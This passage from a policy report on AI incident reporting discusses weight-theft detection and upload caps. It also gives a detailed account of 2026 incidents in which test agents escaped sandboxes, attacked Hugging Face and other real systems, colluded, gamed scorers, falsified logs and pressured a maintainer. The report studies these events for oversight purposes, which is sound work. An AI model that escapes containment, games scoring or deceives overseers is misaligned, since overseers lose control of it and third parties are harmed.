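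The test covered only ten incidents, the assessors were judging their own procedure, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other people might have reached different results. Some of the results are hard to reconstruct. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although criterion 3 does not mention cyberattacks. The deepfake and psychological cases were escalated for severity, although neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so the test shows little about how that trigger would work. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody thought worth recording, so it cannot show how many trivial reports the procedure would produce.

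### Notification before harm in health and nuclear safety

Governments already accept duties to report before they know how bad an event will be. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. The government must do this within 24 hours of assessing the event, even if nobody has died.

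A list cannot include a disease that nobody has seen before, so the regulations add a general test. Officials ask whether an event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread to other countries, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must report the event. AI rules could also combine a short list of events that are always serious with a general test for events nobody foresaw.

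A laboratory test can confirm a case of smallpox, and even one case is extraordinary because the disease no longer exists in nature. There is no comparable test for "loss of control", so a list of reportable AI events would have to describe specific acts, such as an AI system copying its own weights.

Governments may also conceal outbreaks, as China did in the early months of SARS. The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after that epidemic, therefore let the WHO use unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. A similar power would be useful to the overseer of a joint lab, who could act on a tip from a worried engineer or a foreign intelligence service and require the lab to reply by the next day.

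Governments created the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident because the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl explosion. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden picked up the fallout. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Governments had agreed the convention by September, and it came into force in October.

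The convention applies when a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur" and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It cannot wait until people fall ill or the material crosses the border.

Its weakness is that the same state judges whether the accident is serious enough, and "forthwith" sets no specific deadline. A government could still delay reporting an accident it wanted to hide, but it probably couldn't hide it for long, because other countries can detect radioactive fallout, as Sweden did. No instrument abroad can detect that someone has copied a file, so an AI rule needs a fixed deadline and some way to discover unreported incidents.

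### The case against broad triggers

One objection to broad triggers is that they would produce more reports than the overseer could read. Suppose a lab's filters flag 1,000 conversations a day as possible attempts to make a weapon, and its reviewers judge two of them to be serious. The lab would file 365,000 reports a year if it had to report every flag, but only 730 if it had to report just those its reviewers judged serious. The overseer could read 730 reports carefully, but it would be relying on the reviewers' judgment, so it would also need to check a sample of the flags they dismissed.

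The problem is smaller for theft and loss of control. A state agency could handle reports of the dozens of escapes that the Governor of California mentions, even if the true number were several times higher. Firms can also report related incidents together. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

A reporting threshold based on the mere presence of harm won't work for harms that happen all the time. With half a million vulnerable users a week, a trigger based on psychological harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues warn that this would make escalation meaningless, but that ignoring the harm would hide a serious risk. They suggest reporting abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. This approach suits lasting, widespread harms but not a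 first theft or a first engineered pathogen, where there may be no second event to compare with the first.

A more difficult objection is that reporting exposes labs to legal risk. A report of a suspected break-in could become evidence in a lawsuit or alarm investors, so lawyers may advise a lab to read the trigger as narrowly as possible. A lab might even investigate less, to avoid learning enough to form a reasonable belief. The current laws offer some protection. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and New York's gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. But an exempt report could still be used in court.

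A legislature could go further and bar courts from treating a prompt report as an admission of fault, while leaving the lab liable for the underlying carelessness. It should also raise the fine for failing to report. If reporting an incident would cost a lab $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and an unreported incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $25 million for reporting to be cheaper. That is 25 times California's maximum but within the range of the fines for later violations in New York's abandoned version.

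Labs also worry, with good reason, that reports could expose their secrets. A report that explained how an intruder got in could help another intruder, and an agency that collected such reports would be an attractive target for spies. In a joint lab, some of the members receiving the report might be rivals.

An overseer can reduce that risk by requiring only a brief notice at first. The state laws require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Technical evidence can stay at the lab, where inspectors can examine it on secure computers. California already allows only officials who need the information to see reports about internal use. But a brief notice gives responders little information, so the rule should also require the lab to answer follow-up questions within hours.

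These objections are better reasons to word the rules carefully than to wait for an injury. Each also applies to reports made after harm, when a lab has more to fear from lawsuits and its secrets are just as sensitive.

### A sample trigger for each risk

For weight theft, a rule could read:

> A lab must notify the overseer within four hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that a person or an AI system has copied a frontier model's weights without permission, or has gained unauthorised access that would allow copying. The rule also covers unreleased models. The lab must report even if it does not know who was responsible, whether the copying succeeded or whether anyone has been harmed.

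The reference to access matters most, because the theft can still be stopped before the copying starts. The four-hour deadline is a judgement. It gives the lab time for a quick check for obvious mistakes, but a fast thief could finish long before it expires, so the lab must be free to cut off access without waiting for the overseer. The rule would also cover harmless slips, such as a server that gave an employee the wrong permissions for an hour. The overseer could let labs report those in a monthly list of near misses after confirming that nobody used the access.

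For loss of control:

> A lab must notify the overseer within four hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that one of its AI systems has, without permission, broken into a computer or account, copied its own weights, disabled or evaded monitoring, or kept running after an order to stop. An event that begins in a test counts if it affects anything outside the test environment.

This trigger describes acts that an engineer can look for in a log, so nobody has to decide what the system intended. Its last sentence closes a possible gap in SB 53, whose deception clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion is sensible while the behaviour stays inside the test, because labs would otherwise have a reason to test less, but it should not cover a system that leaves the test and attacks a real company. The Hugging Face breach would have met this trigger on the day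 OpenAI had grounds to suspect it.

AI agents will sometimes do small things they should not, such as trying a password they found in a file. If a lab runs millions of agent tasks a day, even a rare fault could produce many reports. The overseer could accept one report for many events with the same cause, if the lab includes how often they occurred and how many tasks it ran.

For catastrophic misuse:

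A lab must notify the overseer within 24 hours when a trained reviewer has reasonable grounds to believe that a user has sought or received a model's help with an attack that could kill or seriously injure more than ten people or disable critical infrastructure. The lab does not have to show that the model's help made a difference. If the attack may be imminent, the lab must also tell the police at once. The lab must review its most serious automated flags within a day.

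A person makes this judgement because an automated filter will confuse a virologist or a novelist with a terrorist. The time limit on reviews prevents a lab from delaying its reports by leaving flags unread. The threshold is ten people rather than SB 53's 50, which would exclude most school shootings. Lowering it further would catch more attacks but would also send more innocent people's conversations to the authorities, which harms those people even if the police take no action.

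The trigger would not require proof that AI had caused anything, so it could apply to a case like the ricin plot if the suspects had discussed it with a model. It would miss people who hid their purpose, split their questions among several labs or used a stolen model on their own computers.

Before adopting the three rules, an overseer can test them by asking a lab to apply the wording to its records from the past year. If one rule would have produced 5,000 reports, it needs a narrower trigger or a way to group the reports. If it would have produced none, the overseer should check whether there were no reportable events or the lab's logs were too poor to show them.

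## Model weight theft: what can be noticed, and when

A duty to report a suspected theft within four hours is useful only if somebody suspects one, and theft of model weights is easy to miss when the original stays in place. Theft is also the most clearly irreversible of the three risks, because the thief can make more copies within hours and store them in several countries. Even if the police later seize a copy, or the thief promises to delete it, nobody can verify that no others exist.

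The American research organisation RAND (2024) reported that one leading model, arguably two, had already "irreversibly leaked", citing incidents at Meta and at the French company Mistral. The public learned of both because copies appeared online, but a government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it.

### How long copying takes

The time a thief needs depends on the size of the model and how fast data can leave the lab:

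copying time = size of the model / outbound data rate

For a model of 2 terabytes, the results are:

| Outbound rate | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days |

Suppose a lab needs 24 hours from the start of the copying to notice it and cut the connection. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief finishes more than 18 hours before the lab cuts the connection. Responding twice as fast would still take 12 hours, which is too slow. If the lab instead caps outbound data at 10 gigabytes a day, a 24-hour response is fast enough to limit the theft to half of one per cent of the model.

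A cap also helps when nobody has noticed the theft. In Mandiant's investigations, spies stayed hidden for a median of 122 days. In that time, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could take 61% of the model, while one sending a megabyte a second could take all of it with more than three months to spare. An investigator's speed makes no difference until somebody raises the alarm. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, therefore calls for limits built into hardware that hold "even if attempts go undetected".

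But an upload cap only delays a thief who is never caught. Some of the intruders Mandiant reported on stayed for nearly 400 days, long enough to copy the whole model at 10 gigabytes a day. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for caps, suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that do not change how the model behaves, so that pieces copied in different weeks would be harder to fit together.

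The cap also needs a wide margin because a thief may be able to shrink the file first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. A file a quarter of the size would take 50 days instead of 200.

### Whether a lab could work under a cap

A lab has to send its customers the text its models write, and that text counts towards the cap. At four bytes each, 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day would come to 400 gigabytes, 40 times the cap in the example.

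Redwood Research proposes keeping a weaker model outside the protected data centre to predict what the stronger one will write. The data centre then sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. Redwood optimistically guesses that this might take a tenth of a bit per token, which would reduce the 400 gigabytes to 1.25. At one bit per token the total would be 12.5 gigabytes, so the lab would need a somewhat higher cap.

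The author, who is not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25% that caps could cheaply prevent all theft except physical theft, and about 60% that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Some experts RAND interviewed thought output limits would be very useful and cost little, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave the protected area, and say a lab needs other safeguards if it isn't. This assumption is easier to meet when only the lab's own researchers use the model, since they can work inside the protected area, than when training is spread over several sites. The draft standard would require any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make multi-site training impractical.

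Legitimate traffic also slows the thief. If customers use eight of the ten gigabytes a day, a thief who takes only the remaining two needs 1,000 days to copy the weights. If the thief takes more, customers will get their answers late and complain.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed limits on outbound data among its security controls. It claimed only that these limits make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, not that they make it impossible. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with checks on what the model sends out, and letting messages leave only in response to requests.

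A cap doesn't protect copies stored somewhere else. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, or from breaking in and using the model where it is. Using the model in place is less serious, because the lab can end it by shutting the intruder out.

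### Signs of theft, from earliest to latest

| Sign | When it appears | Who sees it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest from capable attackers | Months or years before copying | Intelligence agencies, the lab's threat analysts | Almost constant, since a leading lab always attracts interest |
| Unusual access requests | Days to months before | The colleague who has to approve them | Many, because staff change projects |
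| Changed permissions | Minutes to weeks before | Security engineers, automated monitors | Many, mostly routine maintenance |
| Odd outbound traffic | During copying | Network monitors | Few if normal traffic is steady, many if it varies |
| The model turning up elsewhere | After copying, or never | Outside researchers, intelligence agencies | Few if someone can compare the weights, many if only the behaviour looks similar |

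The false-alarm ratings are judgements, since labs publish few figures. Anthropic's February report gives one for a related monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the AI agents that write code inside the company. The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

Interest from capable attackers is the earliest warning sign, but it is little help in predicting when a theft will happen. It may also be getting less informative. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had closed much of the gap in skill and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals, so a lab now has more potential thieves to watch. This warning is a reason to lower the cap or postpone a risky change to the network, but an investigator can't use it to decide where to look.

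Access requests are more useful because a person can check them quickly. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. Suppose staff make 500 requests a month and the approvers find 2% of them odd. That is 1,200 odd requests in ten years, perhaps one of them from a thief. The lab could not shut down its network for each one, but the approver can phone the requester and the requester's manager in a few minutes.

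Several signs in the same week are stronger evidence than any one alone, but less so when they could share an innocent cause. If each of three signs appeared innocently in one week out of ten, and they were independent, all three would coincide in one week out of 1,000. But a new project can produce an access request, a change of permissions and heavier traffic together, so investigators should first check whether an approved project explains all three.

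Outbound traffic is the last sign that can appear in time to stop the copying, and the one a lab can do most to make clearer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that servers running a finished model do one job in a consistent format, so unusual traffic is easier to spot there than on an office network. But at 100 megabytes a second, even with a perfect monitor, a lab has a few hours at most to respond, so an automatic cut-off is safer than a call to someone who may be asleep.

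### How well labs can stop thieves

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

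At the time, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. It listed hardware limits on output under SL4, so a lab could reach SL3 without them. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Outside estimates, including the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, now put the leading labs' security at about SL3. Anthropic's own description is slightly more modest, because it excludes insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders. It also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company.

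*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that Anthropic again excluded state attackers in August and said no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company listed ten controls but redacted its caveats about six of them. The redactions may be sensible, since the caveats could help a thief, but an overseer should ask to read them.

Labs' plans are even harder to judge than their current defences. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the framework did not specify the security measures. Google DeepMind explained that it expected them to change substantially. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the labs, notes that the company reserves roughly SL4 for the stage when people are largely no longer involved in AI research. That seems late,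 because a model approaching that stage would already be well worth stealing.

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their first draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach the same level. Until one of these efforts succeeds, governments should assume that a determined major power could steal a frontier model.

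The August commentary relays Anthropic's argument that weight theft becomes relatively more attractive as labs make it harder to misuse or imitate their models in other ways.

### Unauthorised use and copied behaviour

The best-documented breach of 2026 involved unauthorized use of a model, not theft of its weights. A handful of people in a private online chat got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day in April when the company announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the people worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they kept using the model, though apparently not for hacking.

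Anthropic's later account appears to describe the same breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

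Nobody took any weights. But if a thief had gone unnoticed for the same two weeks, the outcome would have depended almost entirely on the outbound rate. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief could have copied a 2-terabyte model 60 times. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the thief would have copied 7% of it.

Intruders can also take information about how a model works. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. Caps on outbound data are little help here because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation.

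Distillation is a way to imitate a model without obtaining its weights. The imitator asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which protects civilian networks) accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this on a large scale to models including Claude, GPT and Gemini.

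RAND's 2024 study counted distillation among the routes to stealing a model, but an overseer needs separate alarms for it. The lab answers the imitator's questions, so the evidence is in the lab's own customer records. A cap on outbound data is almost useless against distillation because so little data is involved. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. At 100 kilobytes each, these would total one gigabyte, a tenth of the daily allowance in the example. The distilled model is also an imitation and may lack some of the original's abilities.

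Confusing distillation with weight theft can lead an overseer to the wrong response. If a rival's new model behaves much like the lab's own, distillation may explain it, and the lab should check its customer records before announcing a theft. The lab can also stop an ongoing distillation campaign by closing accounts, but that would do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights.

### What an alarm can still achieve after a theft

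A thief with the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards or monitoring, so the most urgent task is to warn the people the thief could harm. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the lab can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them. Suppose the thief needs 30 days to get the model running and find something to attack. If the lab discovers the theft after two days, defenders have 28 days to prepare. If discovery takes 14 days, Mandiant's overall median, they have 16. If it takes 122 days, the attacks may have been going on for three months.

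Defenders can fix some software flaws before any theft, which leaves fewer for a thief to use. Anthropic, for example, started Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, while holding its Mythos models back from general release.

A software fix protects only the users who install it. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in other software for which a fix had been available for more than two years. After a theft, governments could therefore set shorter deadlines for hospitals, power companies and other critical operators to install fixes, and send engineers to those that cannot meet them.

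Governments and cloud companies can also try to deny the thief computing power. RAND identifies only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computers to run the model and knowledge of its design, which the weights may reveal. Cloud companies can refuse to serve a suspect, and governments can block chip sales. This might stop a criminal group from running the model. A state with its own data centres could still run it, though perhaps in fewer copies.

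Naming the thief takes longer, because investigators need evidence they are willing to show. The American agencies' warning about distillation is an example of how governments might name a thief. A public accusation can justify sanctions and make other companies wary of dealing with the accused, but it may also reveal how investigators found out. Warnings to defenders should go out before any accusation, since a hospital can install a patch without knowing who might attack it.

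All of this depends on the lab telling someone. SB 53 does not require the lab to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

### When the suspect is a member of the joint lab

At a joint lab, the thief could be one of the owners. Seconded staff have ordinary reasons to request access, so the early signs are even harder to interpret. A member that helped pay for a model may feel entitled to a copy, so the founding agreement should settle who can have one before any model is trained. Letting every member keep a copy would avoid some disputes, but it would give thieves more places to attack. If each site had an independent 5% chance of losing its copy in a given year, five sites would have a 23% chance of losing at least one.

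The host country is the hardest suspect to guard against. RAND warns that a lab is much harder to protect when the local intelligence services are willing to use state power against domestic targets. The host controls the police and the electricity supply, and its officials could walk in and remove the machines, which a limit on data cables would not prevent. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. The members could also divide the encryption keys among themselves, so that the host could not unlock stored weights alone. Neither measure fully protects a model while it is running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them.

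To guard against theft over the network, a joint lab could install two outbound limiters in a row, supplied by members that do not trust each other, so that a thief would have to defeat both. This adapts an idea from the draft standard, which places two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

Alerts should go to every member at the same time, and a suspected member should have no part in the investigation and no power to delay it. Even then, the suspect's diplomats may argue for days about whether there is a case. If transfers were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, the thief could take at most 3.5% of a 2-terabyte model during a week of argument. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief would have the whole model in under six hours.

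After a theft, the other members can shut the culprit out of future models, a form of pressure they would lack against an outsider. They may hesitate to do so if the culprit supplies the lab's electricity or a third of its budget. A member might also falsely accuse a rival to get it expelled. Each member should therefore receive its own copy of the access logs as the lab creates them, since members would not trust records that only the host holds.

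## Warning signs of loss of control and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

An AI system that is getting out of control may leave more evidence than someone stealing model weights, who tries to leave none. This is because the system often misbehaves in small ways before it does anything serious, and the lab keeps records of its work. But somebody has to understand those records and tell a person who can stop the system. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI had already noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

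### Who noticed what

The tests measured how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. A technical report OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
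| 27 June | Agents explored OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded an internal service, which failed | A monitoring system, then incident responders | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Removed the intruder and replaced stolen credentials |
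| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI, among others | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents misused access to OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

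The on-call staff came close to the truth in June. They traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving around the network during a cybersecurity test, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The explanation may have reassured them because some hacking is expected in such a test. They would probably have reacted more strongly to a human intruder doing the same things.

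After the outage a week later, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the failed service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. The repair had not addressed the models' learned tendency to look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

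Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system used AI to separate real signals from routine noise, and a group of related signals exposed the attack. When the company reported the attack to law enforcement, it could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company therefore had to use a model it could run on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

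When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack they were discussing. OpenAI discovered this three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the discovery as a stunning turn of events. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had found that name by 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing their evidence.

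OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach voluntarily. California later said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. European law might not have required a report either, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

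### How much time OpenAI had

The earliest known message from one agent to others dates from 12 May, giving a warning time of about 60 days before the intrusion began on 11 July. OpenAI took its first containment measures on 20 July, a response time of about 69 days from the same message.

People had less time than that because they did not see the first message when an agent wrote it. The team's observation in late May came about six and a half weeks before the intrusion, the June alert came 14 days before, and the outage alert came six days before. The next alert, on 19 July, came a little over eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended.

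Once staff took an alert seriously, they needed about a day to investigate it, begin containment and tell Hugging Face. At that speed, a decision on 27 June to stop would have taken effect 13 days before the intrusion. The warning signs therefore appeared early enough, and people and tools detected them. The response was late because the people who saw the signs misjudged them or did not pass them on to those who could have acted.

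The figure of 13 days depends on OpenAI keeping the models out of use, not just stopping one test and starting another. Even in July, containment was not complete after the first day. Less than three hours after a monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown could have made that version much harder to find.

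Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have". The important alert is easy to pick out afterwards, and outsiders cannot judge how careless the June decision was without knowing how many similar alerts staff had rightly dismissed. The failure to connect the three warnings is harder to excuse, because although each had an innocent explanation, together they showed agents repeatedly getting around restrictions over about six weeks.

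### Signs that nobody was watching

OpenAI found more signs when it reviewed its training records. Investigators used other AI models to search the text in which its models write out some of their reasoning as they work. Cheating had become more common in the training runs that led to the main model in the breach. Attempts to probe parts of the computer system unrelated to the task had also become more common in at least one of those runs.

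Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

The total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply. A lab that tracked only the total would have missed this rise, so labs have to grade such events by severity as well as count them.

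The choice of tasks was another warning sign. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Since OpenAI chose the tasks and set the reasoning limits, it could have known before the test began which tasks were unsolved and how long agents could reason.

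OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach. Still, it now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, so even a few hours' warning would be useful.

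For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the alarm was real and staff knew roughly what had caused it, but they did not think it was serious enough. A better rule would list the acts that require a pause whatever the explanation, such as agents from separate tests exchanging messages. OpenAI says it is developing such triggers.

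### Similar cases at other organisations

Within weeks, two other labs disclosed that their models had also attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models were working on the real internet after being told they were in a simulation. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. At Meta, according to Scientific American, a model gained internet access through a testing error and exploited a weakness at another company.

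The labs found these cases when they checked their own records after the Hugging Face breach. No alarm had led either lab to disclose them at the time. The cases are evidence that some failures stay hidden until someone looks for them.

Chance has also played a part in detection. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes a case Anthropic disclosed in April, in which an internal version of Mythos gained access it should not have had. The company found out after the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

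The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

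In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, the team running the test began reviewing them within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. General network monitoring detected the transfers, and AISI thinks a monitor designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. OpenAI's announcement of its own breach a week earlier probably helped AISI respond quickly, because it gave staff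 reason to be suspicious of unusual transfers from a hacking test.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in all these incidents was a lack of monitoring. His explanation fits Anthropic, Meta and AISI better than OpenAI. OpenAI lacked monitors that read the agents' reasoning during the test, but its other monitors triggered alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

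### What kind of warning the breach was

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", and the warning arguably worked. The agents copied private code and some data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. Companies learned what groups of agents could do from an incident that did fairly little harm. OpenAI then delayed some of its training and extended its monitoring, and other labs searched their records.

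However, the harm was limited by when the agents' runs ended and what the agents wanted, rather than by anyone raising an alarm. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, when OpenAI did not yet know there was an attack. The agents mostly wanted to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents with a more destructive aim would have had the same eight days before OpenAI noticed.

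The breach can also be read as showing that alarms fail inside labs. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it looked like a big warning from the outside, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. People who have seen many harmless escapes may not react to the next one. This is avoidable, as AISI's staff showed when they stopped everything within an hour of a fairly vague alert. But a lab racing to release a model has more to lose from a pause than a government institute does.

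Better containment would help but would not be enough by itself. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect tighter security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically isolate high-risk systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was never fully sealed, because agents could use a service that downloaded software.

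Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is more pessimistic. Writing for herself rather than for her employer, METR, she argued in late August that the breach might be the last warning this clear. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case involved a single agent altering the tests used to grade its work. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

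Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She expects them to be able to do this within about six months. Such agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, making each generation harder to detect than the last. The July agents were fairly easy to find because they were trying to deceive a scorer, not an investigator.

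Good evidence supports part of this argument. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the records they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples they saw were small. The agents had meant to fool the scorer, but the same method would mislead a person reading the record. In AISI's incident, an agent tried to deceive people about what it had done. After someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

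There is less evidence that agents would try to gain a lasting presence inside a company, or that they could keep one. OpenAI found little sign that its agents had tried to evade human reviewers, and found that the instructions and controls in its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold, although labs often remove such controls for tests. Cotra's six-month forecast is about ability, and an able model may not try. But an overseer who waits for a second clear warning is assuming that agents' misconduct will stay easy to find, and the July records give some reason to doubt that.

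### When a model thinks it is being tested

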